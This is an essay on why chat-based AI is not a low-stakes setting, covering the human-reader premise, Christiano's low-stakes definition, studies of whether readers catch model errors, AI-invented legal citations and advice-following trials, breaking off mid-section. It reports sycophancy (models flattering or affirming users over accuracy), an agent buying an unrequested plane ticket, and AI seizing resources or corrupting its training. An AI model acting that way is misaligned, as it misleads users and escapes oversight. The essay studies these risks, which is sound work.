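# Arguments that conversational AI is not a low-stakes setting

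## Why chat is often held to a lower standard than agents

Conversational AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers people in messages, and the person decides what to do with each reply. An AI agent carries out actions itself, such as sending an email, buying a ticket, deleting a file or running code, and usually works over several steps. Both normally run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. The same model can fill either role, depending on which tools a developer connects to it.

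AI alignment means making AI systems act in line with the intentions and interests of the people they serve. A common view is that a chatbot doesn't need to be as well aligned as an agent, because a person reads each answer before anything happens and can reject a bad one. We can call this reason the *human-reader premise*. If it is sound, developers can sensibly spend most of their safety effort on agents, but if it is wrong, flaws in chat do more damage than the lower standard allows for.

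### The case for the lower standard

The plainest statement of this idea is in guidance from EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology. EngX tells readers to separate advice from action before they consider any other control, because advice is easy to review afterwards and actions are harder to undo. Summarising, drafting and recommending count as advice, while sending, approving, buying, deleting and deploying count as actions. A model that is fine for drafting an email may be unacceptable for sending it. The guidance sets out four levels: suggest, draft, route (prepare a change and pass it on for approval) and execute. Each level calls for tighter limits and more human approval than the last. EngX also recommends a "safe mode" for an agent that starts to misbehave, in which the operator turns off sending and updating but leaves summarising and drafting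 on, so the agent works much like a chatbot.

Agents cause worry partly because they can repeat a mistake many times. EngX points out that whether a 3 per cent failure rate is tolerable depends on how much harm a failure does and how quickly it can recur. A wrong decision that would matter little once can become an incident when an agent applies it to 5,000 support tickets. Kaffes, drawing on experience as a systems researcher, adds in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that an agent's actions cannot always be undone, and that hours or days may pass before anyone notices that one of them was wrong.

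*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late for a refund. A chatbot with the same misunderstanding would have suggested the flight, and the user would have ignored it. The white paper adds that agents often need long runs of correct steps, so rare errors compound. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of its steps, independently each time, has roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one error in fifty steps. In a chat, a person can intervene after each step. The white paper therefore recommends that the user approve each irreversible action, such as a large payment. It also allows that reliability may matter less for a low-stakes task if the interface sets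 the user's expectations properly, but it does not extend this allowance to chat in general.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, also contrasts agents with systems that simply produce text or images for people to review. According to the report, agents pose heightened risks because their autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a similar contrast at the TED conference in April 2025. He described learning to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", and said a mistake is "much higher stakes" once an AI can click around a user's computer and use the user's accounts (The Singju Post, *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and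 Power*, 2025).

The strongest argument for the lower standard is that a chatbot can change the world only through a person. That person has common sense, has information about their own situation that the model lacks, and has good reason to check the answer because they will usually bear the consequences. Most bad answers therefore waste only a little reading time. Any error the person misses affects one reader at a time, and the developer can fix the fault in the next version. An agent without an approval step has none of this protection and works at machine speed.

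The comparative part of this seems right. Take a given model and a given task, and giving the model the power to act removes a check without adding one. But none of these sources shows that the check works well in chat. They mostly take the reader for granted, because their subject is what happens when the reader is gone. (Nor is the boundary sharp: Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and a model such as GPT-4.)

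### What the reader has to do

For the premise to protect anyone, four conditions have to hold:

1. The reader notices the flaw.
2. The reader judges the answer freely, which means that the conversation itself has not bent the beliefs or feelings the reader is judging with.
3. The reader can decline to act, and has the time, the alternatives and the composure to do so.
4. Any damage that gets through is small, and someone can correct it.

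A programmer who asks for a short function and then runs the tests satisfies all four conditions, but someone with chest pains at two in the morning who asks whether to go to hospital may satisfy none of them. Both are using the same product, so whether the premise holds depends on who is asking, what they are asking about, and what state they are in, rather than on chat itself.

Writers who recommend human approval for agents also worry about how well it works. Shavit and colleagues note that a user who must approve many decisions has to approve each one quickly, and they ask how to stop review from becoming a "rubber stamp". EngX warns that requiring approval for everything makes approval routine, which is itself a risk. It advises saving human review for the steps where it changes the outcome and giving the reviewer a short packet with the proposed action, the key inputs, the reason, what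 happens next and how to undo it. In chat, everything requires the user's approval, and the user gets no such packet.

The International AI Safety Report contrasts agents with text that a person reviews, but it also says that having a human in the loop is "often impractical". One of its examples is decision-making that happens too quickly, "such as in chat applications with millions of users". The two passages are probably consistent, because the second concerns oversight that the company running a system designs into it, so the person who cannot keep up is most naturally a reviewer on the company's side. The user still reads the answer. But the passage implies that the user is the only human reader, and that nobody with training, a checklist or a view of other people's conversations looks at the answer first.

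Bengio and colleagues add that people in the loop tend to show automation bias, trusting an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. The documented reliability failures they list include legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents and invented reduced-fare policies for bereaved passengers. In each case, somebody could have checked the text. These cases show that flaws do get past readers, but not how often.

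### Training on human approval

The way developers train chat models is relevant to both noticing and free judgement. A model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then adjust its behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers usually use this feedback to build a second model that predicts how much a person would like a given answer, and they tune the chat model to score well on that prediction. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main way to fine-tune AI models is to train them towards outputs that human annotators rate positively.

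Raters' approval is a flawed measure of benefit because raters make mistakes, have biases and cannot check everything. As one example, the Report uses a question about whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Even an experienced doctor would need time and careful attention to tell whether the model's answer is right, and a rater without medical training can only judge how well it reads.

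The method can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In the Report's example, a user shares a haiku whose last line has six syllables instead of five. The model praises the poem's haunting atmosphere and never mentions the extra syllable. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues reported a more consequential form, in which some systems affirm what they infer the user already believes instead of giving a truthful answer the user might disagree with.

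This matters for the premise because a person's reaction to an answer is both the safeguard and the training target. Training on approval removes errors that raters notice and dislike, but it does little about errors they miss and can encourage errors they enjoy. A model trained this way would probably have fewer flaws overall, but the remaining ones would be harder to see on average. Researchers are developing ways for AI tools to help people evaluate difficult answers, but Bengio and colleagues consider these methods only partly reliable, and how much developers use them on the most advanced models is not public.

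### An argument against the chatbot default

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, a paper for the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that chat is a harmless default, arguing that the chatbot is "not a neutral interface choice". Their argument covers general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not customer-service bots or specialist tools that assume an expert user.

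The argument is that the design of chatbots sets off a causal chain. Chatbots give a single authoritative answer, users cannot inspect the reasoning behind it, and there is almost no barrier to use. These design choices create an illusion of authority, which weakens users' own judgement. Employers and institutions then come to expect people to use chatbots, investment follows, and reliance deepens. The eventual effects include loss of skills for individuals, and displaced workers, environmental damage and concentrated economic power for society.

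The early links bear most directly on the human-reader premise. A search engine returns a list of sources for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one composed answer and doesn't show what it left out. Users can type anything they like, which feels like control, but disputing an answer takes skill and effort and may not change much. Ghosh and colleagues argue that even citations can work against the reader, because they suggest that the answer has already been checked. They recall ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's therapist program of the 1960s, which gave people a compelling illusion of empathy even though they knew it was a simple pattern-matcher.

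They also borrow researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which responsibility for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human. The premise that a human reader is the safeguard encourages this, because a harmful outcome then looks like the reader's failure.

The paper synthesises other people's findings and reports no new experiment, and the links in its argument vary in strength. Its material on data centres, electricity prices and wages concerns the industry that chat has built and has little bearing on the danger of a given answer. It compares chatbots mainly with search engines and specialised tools, so it cannot show that chat is as risky as an agent. It also acknowledges that chatbots have legitimate benefits, and that carefully designed mental-health chatbots with a narrow scope can be of some help. But one of its examples exposes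 a gap in the premise that the four conditions do not cover, because a reader is a safeguard only against harms he would want to prevent. People can now easily make sexual deepfakes of someone else by asking for them in plain language. The reader gets exactly what he asked for, and the person who is hurt never sees the conversation.

### What "low stakes" means

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more exact form of the requirement that damage be small and correctable. He defined a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This excludes, for example, situations where AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Christiano, who was not writing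 about chatbots, wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of preventing rare catastrophes, and to work on the training objective first.

The formal version needs a few symbols. Suppose a system receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T].

- T is the number of decisions.
- U[t](y) is the expected utility, or overall value, if the system outputs y at step t and behaves in a fully aligned way ever after. The difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) therefore isolates what hangs on that one output.
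- ρ (rho) is an upper bound on this difference, and so the most that any single output can cost.
- k is the latency. Developers can train on everything up to step t in time for the decision at step t + k, so a newly exposed flaw can persist for about k decisions.

The goal is for total utility to differ from what an aligned model would have achieved by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T.

The bound on the total shortfall grows with √T, so with a hundred times as many decisions it is only ten times as large, and the permitted shortfall *per decision* falls to a tenth. Each bad output does at most ρ damage, and about k of them can occur before retraining takes effect, so about ρk damage is possible before repair. If that is comparable to everything at stake, the guarantee is worthless, because a system could lose everything while staying within the bound.

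The argument for the bound starts from the loss at step t, which is U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y*[t] is the output of an aligned model. Since U[t] already assumes aligned behaviour afterwards, U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]), so the intermediate terms cancel when the losses are added up. The sum is the total shortfall against the aligned model, which learning theorists call regret. For convex problems (roughly, those with a bowl-shaped error surface), the standard training method provably keeps regret to the order of √T. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but Christiano offered heuristic reasons to expect something similar and was prepared to revise the view if experiments went against it.

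The argument is hard to apply to chat for two reasons. First, it assumes that developers have a perfect objective and can compute U exactly. In practice, their objective is largely human approval, and sycophantic answers score well on that. Retraining on more of the same feedback may not shrink the shortfall and could widen it. Second, k is a number of decisions, not days, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will give a great many answers before even a quick repair.

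People who use the phrase "low stakes" as reassurance tend to leave out another of Christiano's warnings. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in small steps over thousands of days, AI could do enormous harm if people could not understand what it was doing. The situation would deteriorate gradually, "in a thousand tiny pieces". Small, repeated shifts in what people believe or whom they rely on would fit that description better than any single bad answer.

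### Low stakes for whom

"Low-stakes" is ambiguous here because Christiano's definition treats utility as a total for everyone. Retraining cannot reverse a death, which is as great a loss as any for the person and their family but small relative to the total value at stake for humanity. A chat service can therefore be low-stakes in the technical sense, with a tiny ρk relative to that total, even though some of its conversations have the highest stakes their users will ever face.

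Matthew Raine's son Adam, aged 16, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which the family holds responsible. Raine testified to a United States Senate subcommittee that September. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) quoted Altman's remark about getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low, which he said Altman made on the day Adam died, and asked, "low stakes for who?" Raine's family was suing OpenAI, and his account of what caused the death is one side of a dispute, but his question is valid however that dispute ends. Altman was presumably comparing present systems with more powerful future ones, and the remark may well be true in that sense without the stakes being low for the people whose conversations supply the feedback. Christiano's definition helps in judging whether developers can learn from mistakes before one becomes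 unrecoverable for the world, but it doesn't measure how much protection a single user should have.

### The parts of the risk

A simple product keeps the pieces apart. It is an illustration, not an established model:

expected harm = N × e × (1 − d) × a × h

| Symbol | Meaning | Section that examines it |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of conversations | How rare failures add up, and how fast they are corrected |
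| e | flaw rate: share of conversations with a potentially harmful flaw | How rare failures add up, and how fast they are corrected |
| d | detection rate: share of those flaws that the reader notices and rejects | Whether readers notice the errors |
| a | follow rate: share of unnoticed flaws that the reader acts on | What happens when people act on a chatbot's advice |
| h | average harm per flaw acted on | Harm to vulnerable users in long conversations |

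The human-reader premise amounts to a claim that d is close to 1, or that a or h is close to 0. Any one of these would keep the product small, provided N is not too large. For an agent with no approval step, d is 0 and a is 1, so the expression reduces to N × e × h. Persuasion has no symbol of its own, but a chatbot that changes what its reader believes can both lower d and raise a (see "How chatbots change what people believe").

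The formula leaves out harm to third parties and the slow accumulation that worried Christiano. It also misleads if its terms are averaged separately. A frightened or isolated user may be less likely to spot a bad answer (low d), more likely to follow it (high a) and more badly hurt by the result (high h). When these occur in the same people, the true expected harm is greater than the product of the averages, and a study of typical users will not reveal the difference.

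## Whether readers notice the errors

The human-reader premise depends most on d, the share of flaws that the reader notices and rejects. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot reads its answers, but far fewer people check them, and many errors are noticed only when someone checks.

### Why reading is not checking

Suppose a tenant doesn't know how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent, and asks a chatbot. If the true answer is sixty days and the chatbot answers thirty, nothing in the sentence looks wrong, because a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. People who are out of their depth often reveal it through hesitation or muddled prose, but a chatbot's mistakes seldom come with such warnings.

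To check the answer, the tenant would have to find and read the local law, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Someone who did this every time would have little reason to use a chatbot, so most people presumably check only when an answer seems wrong, and miss the errors that seem plausible.

People also come to trust a chatbot by using it for tasks where its mistakes are few and easy to see. The same tenant may have spent months asking it to reword emails and plan meals. A mistake about tenancy law is much harder to see, and a tenant who never discovers it will remember the answer as correct. People's own experience therefore tends to make a chatbot look more reliable than it is, especially on the subjects they know least about.

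Readers can easily test some answers, such as a short piece of code, but errors are harder to notice in answers they can't easily test, including many about law, money and health.

### How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly measured whether people notice a model's errors in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States forty questions each, with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

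A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues compared these hidden probabilities with participants' estimates. One measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent and perfect judgement 100. The models' hidden probabilities scored 75 to 78 per cent, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60. The explanations therefore gave readers very little of the models' usable information about which answers were doubtful.

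The researchers call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's confidence matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap arose mainly because people overestimated how reliable the answers were.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Long explanations raised people's confidence without helping them pick out the wrong answers. Readers of long explanations scored 54 per cent on the same measure, compared with 57 per cent for readers who saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

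Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Human raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so training on their approval may produce explanations that are more convincing than they should be. Alternatively, a model that has committed to an answer may produce whatever text best fits it. The first cause would be a measurable case of the problem with training on approval, but the study tested neither.

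Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at spotting wrong answers about it. Few of them were specialists, so this is stronger evidence about people's confidence in their knowledge than about expertise.

### Whether people reject wrong answers when nobody asks them to judge

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to rate each answer, which invites suspicion in a way that ordinary use does not. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, came closer to ordinary use by giving people problems to solve and an assistant they could consult or ignore.

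Their three experiments, with a total of 1,372 participants, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes a little work. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, and it sounded confident when it was wrong. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, the assistant ran on GPT-4o.

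In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. The effect on their scores was large:

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77 per cent against 65), although about half of what it told them was false. Their confidence did not reliably fall as it gave them more wrong answers.

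Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from handing a defined task to a tool such as a calculator, because the person adopts the system's judgement as their own. It is closely related to automation bias, and the experiments test under controlled conditions how strong that bias can be with a chatbot. The share of wrong answers that people rejected, about 20 per cent in the first experiment, gives a rough estimate of d.

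A thirty-second time limit barely changed how often people followed a wrong answer, which suggests that haste was not the main reason they did so. Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group, but still failed to reject more than half.

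These percentages would not carry over directly to everyday chat. People might well have reached the same wrong answers unaided, which probably made those answers harder to reject than an average error. But an assistant that is wrong half the time gives users many more chances to become suspicious than a commercial product does.

Relying on a chatbot can be a sensible policy overall, so it would also be unfair to call the participants foolish. If right and wrong answers were equally common, people with the assistant would have solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 45.8 per cent for people working alone. On these figures, an assistant that was right on more than about 36 per cent of the puzzles would have raised the average score. But a reader who relies on a system, however sensibly, does not provide the safeguard against its errors that the human-reader premise needs.

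All the models in these studies are much less capable than those of late 2026. This hardly affects Shaw and Nave's result, because they scripted the errors themselves and measured how people responded. It matters more for Steyvers and colleagues' result, since newer models may be better or worse at conveying doubt. Court records are more recent, and they involve readers who had much better reasons to check for errors.

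### Invented citations in court

If d is close to 1 anywhere, it should be when lawyers check the citations in their own filings. Lawyers are trained, have a professional duty to check what they file, and face penalties if they don't. In United States federal courts, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Citations are also among the easiest claims to check, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case.

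In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a public database of similar decisions. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

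In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) issued an order about faulty citations in a brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to prepare an outline for the brief and sent it to colleagues at a second firm without telling them where the research came from. They put the research into the brief, and apparently nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

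Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing that part of the case, could not find two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. The same day, they sent back a corrected version that left out those two citations but still contained about half a dozen other errors. Wilner learned that AI was involved only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves. He struck the briefs, refused the client the documents she was seeking, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

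Wilner, an experienced judge, wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities in the brief. He discovered that the brief contained invented law only when he looked up the authorities in a legal database, and he added that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

In a similar English case, the Crown Prosecution Service cited two non-existent authorities in opposing an extradition appeal, and junior counsel then repeated both in another document, the Law Gazette reported. The prosecutors told the High Court that the "operative cause" was human failure to verify the citations, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. The errors came to light before the hearing and did not affect the judgment. Both cases show how easily a second reader can assume that the first one checked.

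It is harder to say how common such failures are. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a legal software company, gives a figure of about one documented instance for every 41,000 United States court cases filed since the start of 2023. But most of those cases may have involved no AI research, and the count leaves out fake citations that nobody caught and errors that lawyers found before filing. The database therefore covers only errors that were filed and later caught, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it. It does show that training, duty and the threat of punishment do not reliably make people check.

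The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall may be due to a delay in finding decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at 712 decisions in late December 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total. Charlotin has probably found more older decisions since then, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

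The errors are also changing. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief before the court contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. One of the misstatements concerned a real decision on the right subject, which the brief said had overturned a penalty when it had upheld one. A reader who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

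### What helps readers to check

Some users do check. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did well on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow the assistant into an error, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to. Detection rates therefore vary widely around the average d. People who trusted AI more also consulted it more often, so at least as far as trust is concerned, the people who use the chatbot most are also the least likely to detect its errors.

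Incentives and feedback roughly doubled the rejection of wrong answers, but Shaw and Nave always applied the two together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects. The lawyers in *Lacey* had strong incentives but, like most chatbot users, no immediate feedback. A person who acts on bad advice may not learn that it was bad until months later, if at all.

Warnings that match the model's confidence are another option. Steyvers and colleagues had the models produce answers that began with a statement of being sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then selected those whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People judged the reliability of these answers better, and both gaps narrowed. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes cannot do this, because it appears under every answer, right or wrong.

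However, readers who know that an answer is doubtful may still be unable to find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. Participants agreed with the model in 82 per cent of responses. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Participants could rely only on their own knowledge. Outside a laboratory, a doubtful reader can check other sources or ask someone, so the benefit of matched wording is probably larger than these experiments could show.

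Links to sources make it easier to check an answer, but they don't guarantee that it is correct. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found errors of this kind in 17 to 33 per cent of responses from legal research tools that retrieve real documents. Newer tools may well do better. The larger limitation is that links protect only readers who open them and read the sources. For readers who don't, Ghosh and colleagues' worry still applies that citations make an answer look already checked.

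Hicks, writing for the non-profit Free Law Project, describes which checks catch which legal errors. A free lookup tool will expose a case that does not exist, which is the error better models are most likely to stop making. Someone has to read a real case carefully to find that it does not support the point. Discovering that a later court set the decision aside usually takes a paid research service, and only a lawyer who knows the client will notice an argument that concedes too much. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes made the last two kinds of error in recent testing.

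### Rarer errors and vigilance

The best reply to these arguments is that models are improving. A lower flaw rate protects careless and careful readers alike, without requiring anyone to change their habits. But as the flaw rate (e) falls, the rate at which readers notice flaws (d) may fall too.

One reason is that readers may pay less attention to errors when errors are rare. Psychologists who study visual search tasks, such as baggage screening, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reading advice is a different task, and neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave tested a chatbot that was seldom wrong, so the size of the effect in chat is unknown. Still, people who trusted the assistant more rejected fewer of its errors, and people will trust a chatbot more if it is nearly always right.

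If developers remove the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones are harder to catch, and d falls even if readers are as alert as before. The shift from fake cases to false quotations looks like an example. Readers may also lose the skills they need to catch errors. Shaw and Nave mention research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to the system became worse at diagnosis without it. That system analysed images rather than holding a conversation, but someone who stops doing legal research or arithmetic could plausibly lose the ability to check such work.

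We can calculate whether a falling d can cancel out the benefit of a falling e. The number of missed errors is N × e × (1 − d), the first part of the harm formula. Suppose that e halves from 4 per cent to 2 per cent across a million conversations (N), so that the number of flawed conversations drops from 40,000 to 20,000. The figures are invented, except that d in the last row starts at 42 per cent, the rounded detection rate of Shaw and Nave's paid participants.

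| d before | Missed before | d after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 | 85% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 80% | 4,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 75% | 5,000 |
| 42% | 23,200 | 0% | 20,000 |

When the error rate e halves, readers miss more errors in total only if the share they miss more than doubles. Readers who used to catch 90 per cent of errors missed one in ten, so a modest loss of vigilance, to missing more than one in five, is enough to raise the total. Readers who caught less than half already missed more than half, so that share cannot double. For them, halving the error rate always reduces the number of missed errors, even if they stop checking altogether.

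The danger from rarer errors is therefore greatest where readers now check well, as professional reviewers or careful programmers might. If ordinary chatbot users detect errors at anything like the rates in Shaw and Nave's experiments, they can't become much less vigilant, so better models will help them almost regardless of how they react. Larger improvements are also harder to cancel out by checking less. If the flaw rate fell to a tenth of its old level, readers could miss more errors than before only if they had been catching more than 90 per cent of them.

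## What happens when people act on a chatbot's advice

An error that the reader misses does harm only if the reader acts on it. Poor detection would matter less if people only browsed chatbots' answers and used other sources for important decisions, because the follow rate (a) or the average harm (h) in the harm formula would then be low.

### How often people ask what to do

Requests for guidance are among the most common uses of chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of them. Practical guidance alone accounts for around 29 per cent, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. But the category is broad enough to include tutoring, which makes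 up roughly 10 per cent of all messages, and ideas for everyday tasks.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a narrower count, covering only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. These made up about 6 per cent of roughly 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Health and wellness accounted for 27 per cent of the guidance conversations, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. Some questions had obvious stakes, including those about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt.

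In February 2026, 20 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked a wider question a few days later and found that 32 per cent had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Sixteen per cent of all adults had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. This use is hard to call low-stakes, because a person who wrongly decides to stay at home won't see the doctor who might have caught the mistake. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29 per cent of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier.

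About one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, according to a Gallup survey reported in Morga's (2026) *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, but only 3 per cent of adults trusted AI "a great deal" to manage money. Stanford researchers analysed a large sample of Claude conversations and rated nearly a quarter of those about legal and financial guidance as high-stakes, according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by the compliance company Captain Compliance.

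### Whether people follow the advice

Chat records cannot show what people do after a conversation ends, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a randomised trial and contacted the participants again weeks later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it, along with surveys of mood and well-being.

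The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In eight of the groups, the model discussed the participant's chosen topic. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions or general advice, and whether the model was given the participant's personal details and survey answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about their hobbies or interests. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the advice.

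| Participants | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| All eight advice groups | 75.6% |
| Model could see personal details | 77.7% |
| Model could not see personal details | 73.6% |
| Control group (hobbies and interests) | 59.5% |

The stakes made little difference. The researchers used language models to rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found no reliable link between these ratings and whether people followed the advice. People followed more than 60 per cent of the advice rated high-stakes or very high-stakes. The severity of the problem mattered somewhat more. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems, but 62 per cent of those who described their problem as very severe also said they had followed the advice.

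The 75.6 per cent figure warrants some caution. It is self-reported, and some participants may have said yes to please the researchers or because they would have done the same thing anyway. The control group's 59.5 per cent suggests that people readily report following all sorts of suggestions. Most participants also brought fairly low-stakes problems, so the trial is weaker evidence about the most serious decisions.

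The follow rate in the harm formula is for flawed advice, but the participants saw almost none. An automated filter, trained on ratings by doctors, counsellors and other professionals, checked every message and replaced harmful ones before participants could read them. Flawed advice looks like ordinary advice to a reader who hasn't noticed the flaw, so the rate for ordinary advice is a reasonable first estimate. It may be somewhat too high, because people may stop following bad advice if it proves unpleasant or impractical.

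After reviewing the messages flagged by the filter by hand, the researchers judged that 0.09 per cent of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or just under 1 per cent, would have seen at least one such message. Instructions that stressed safety did not detectably lower the rate. For everyday personal questions, the model's advice was usually sound, and people usually acted on it. Participants were safe mainly because of the sound advice and the filter, since their own reluctance to act added little protection.

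Younger participants, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. The model's overall sycophancy was not clearly related to whether people followed its advice, but an exploratory analysis linked flattery in particular to a higher rate of following it. These are correlations, and participants shaped their own conversations, so a trait such as eagerness to change might explain both the kind of advice a person received and their decision to follow it.

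### Whether the advice did any good

Luettgau and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored lower than people who had talked about hobbies. The difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. Letting the model see personal details helped a little, but even then the advice groups were no better off than the control group.

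The average could have hidden a minority who became much worse, so the researchers also looked at two short screening tests for depression and anxiety. In each group, about 6 to 8 per cent of participants got noticeably worse and crossed the threshold for possible illness. The rate was similar whether people had discussed their problems or their hobbies, so there is no sign in the trial that the advice caused the decline.

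People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. But this was equally true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies, so the difference probably reflects the sort of person who follows advice, or a general benefit of trying something new.

A single conversation on an ordinary problem did no measurable lasting damage, but its influence also had no measurable benefit to well-being to set against the risks. The trial did not measure the quality of decisions, so a person might still have made a better career decision without feeling any happier three weeks later. It also did not test repeated conversations or people in crisis.

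### When the person spoils a correct answer

In a trial of medical self-assessment led by the University of Oxford, which Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*, people using a model did worse than the model alone. Defenders of the human-reader premise expect a person and a model together to do at least as well as the model alone, because the reader will accept the good answers and reject some of the bad ones.

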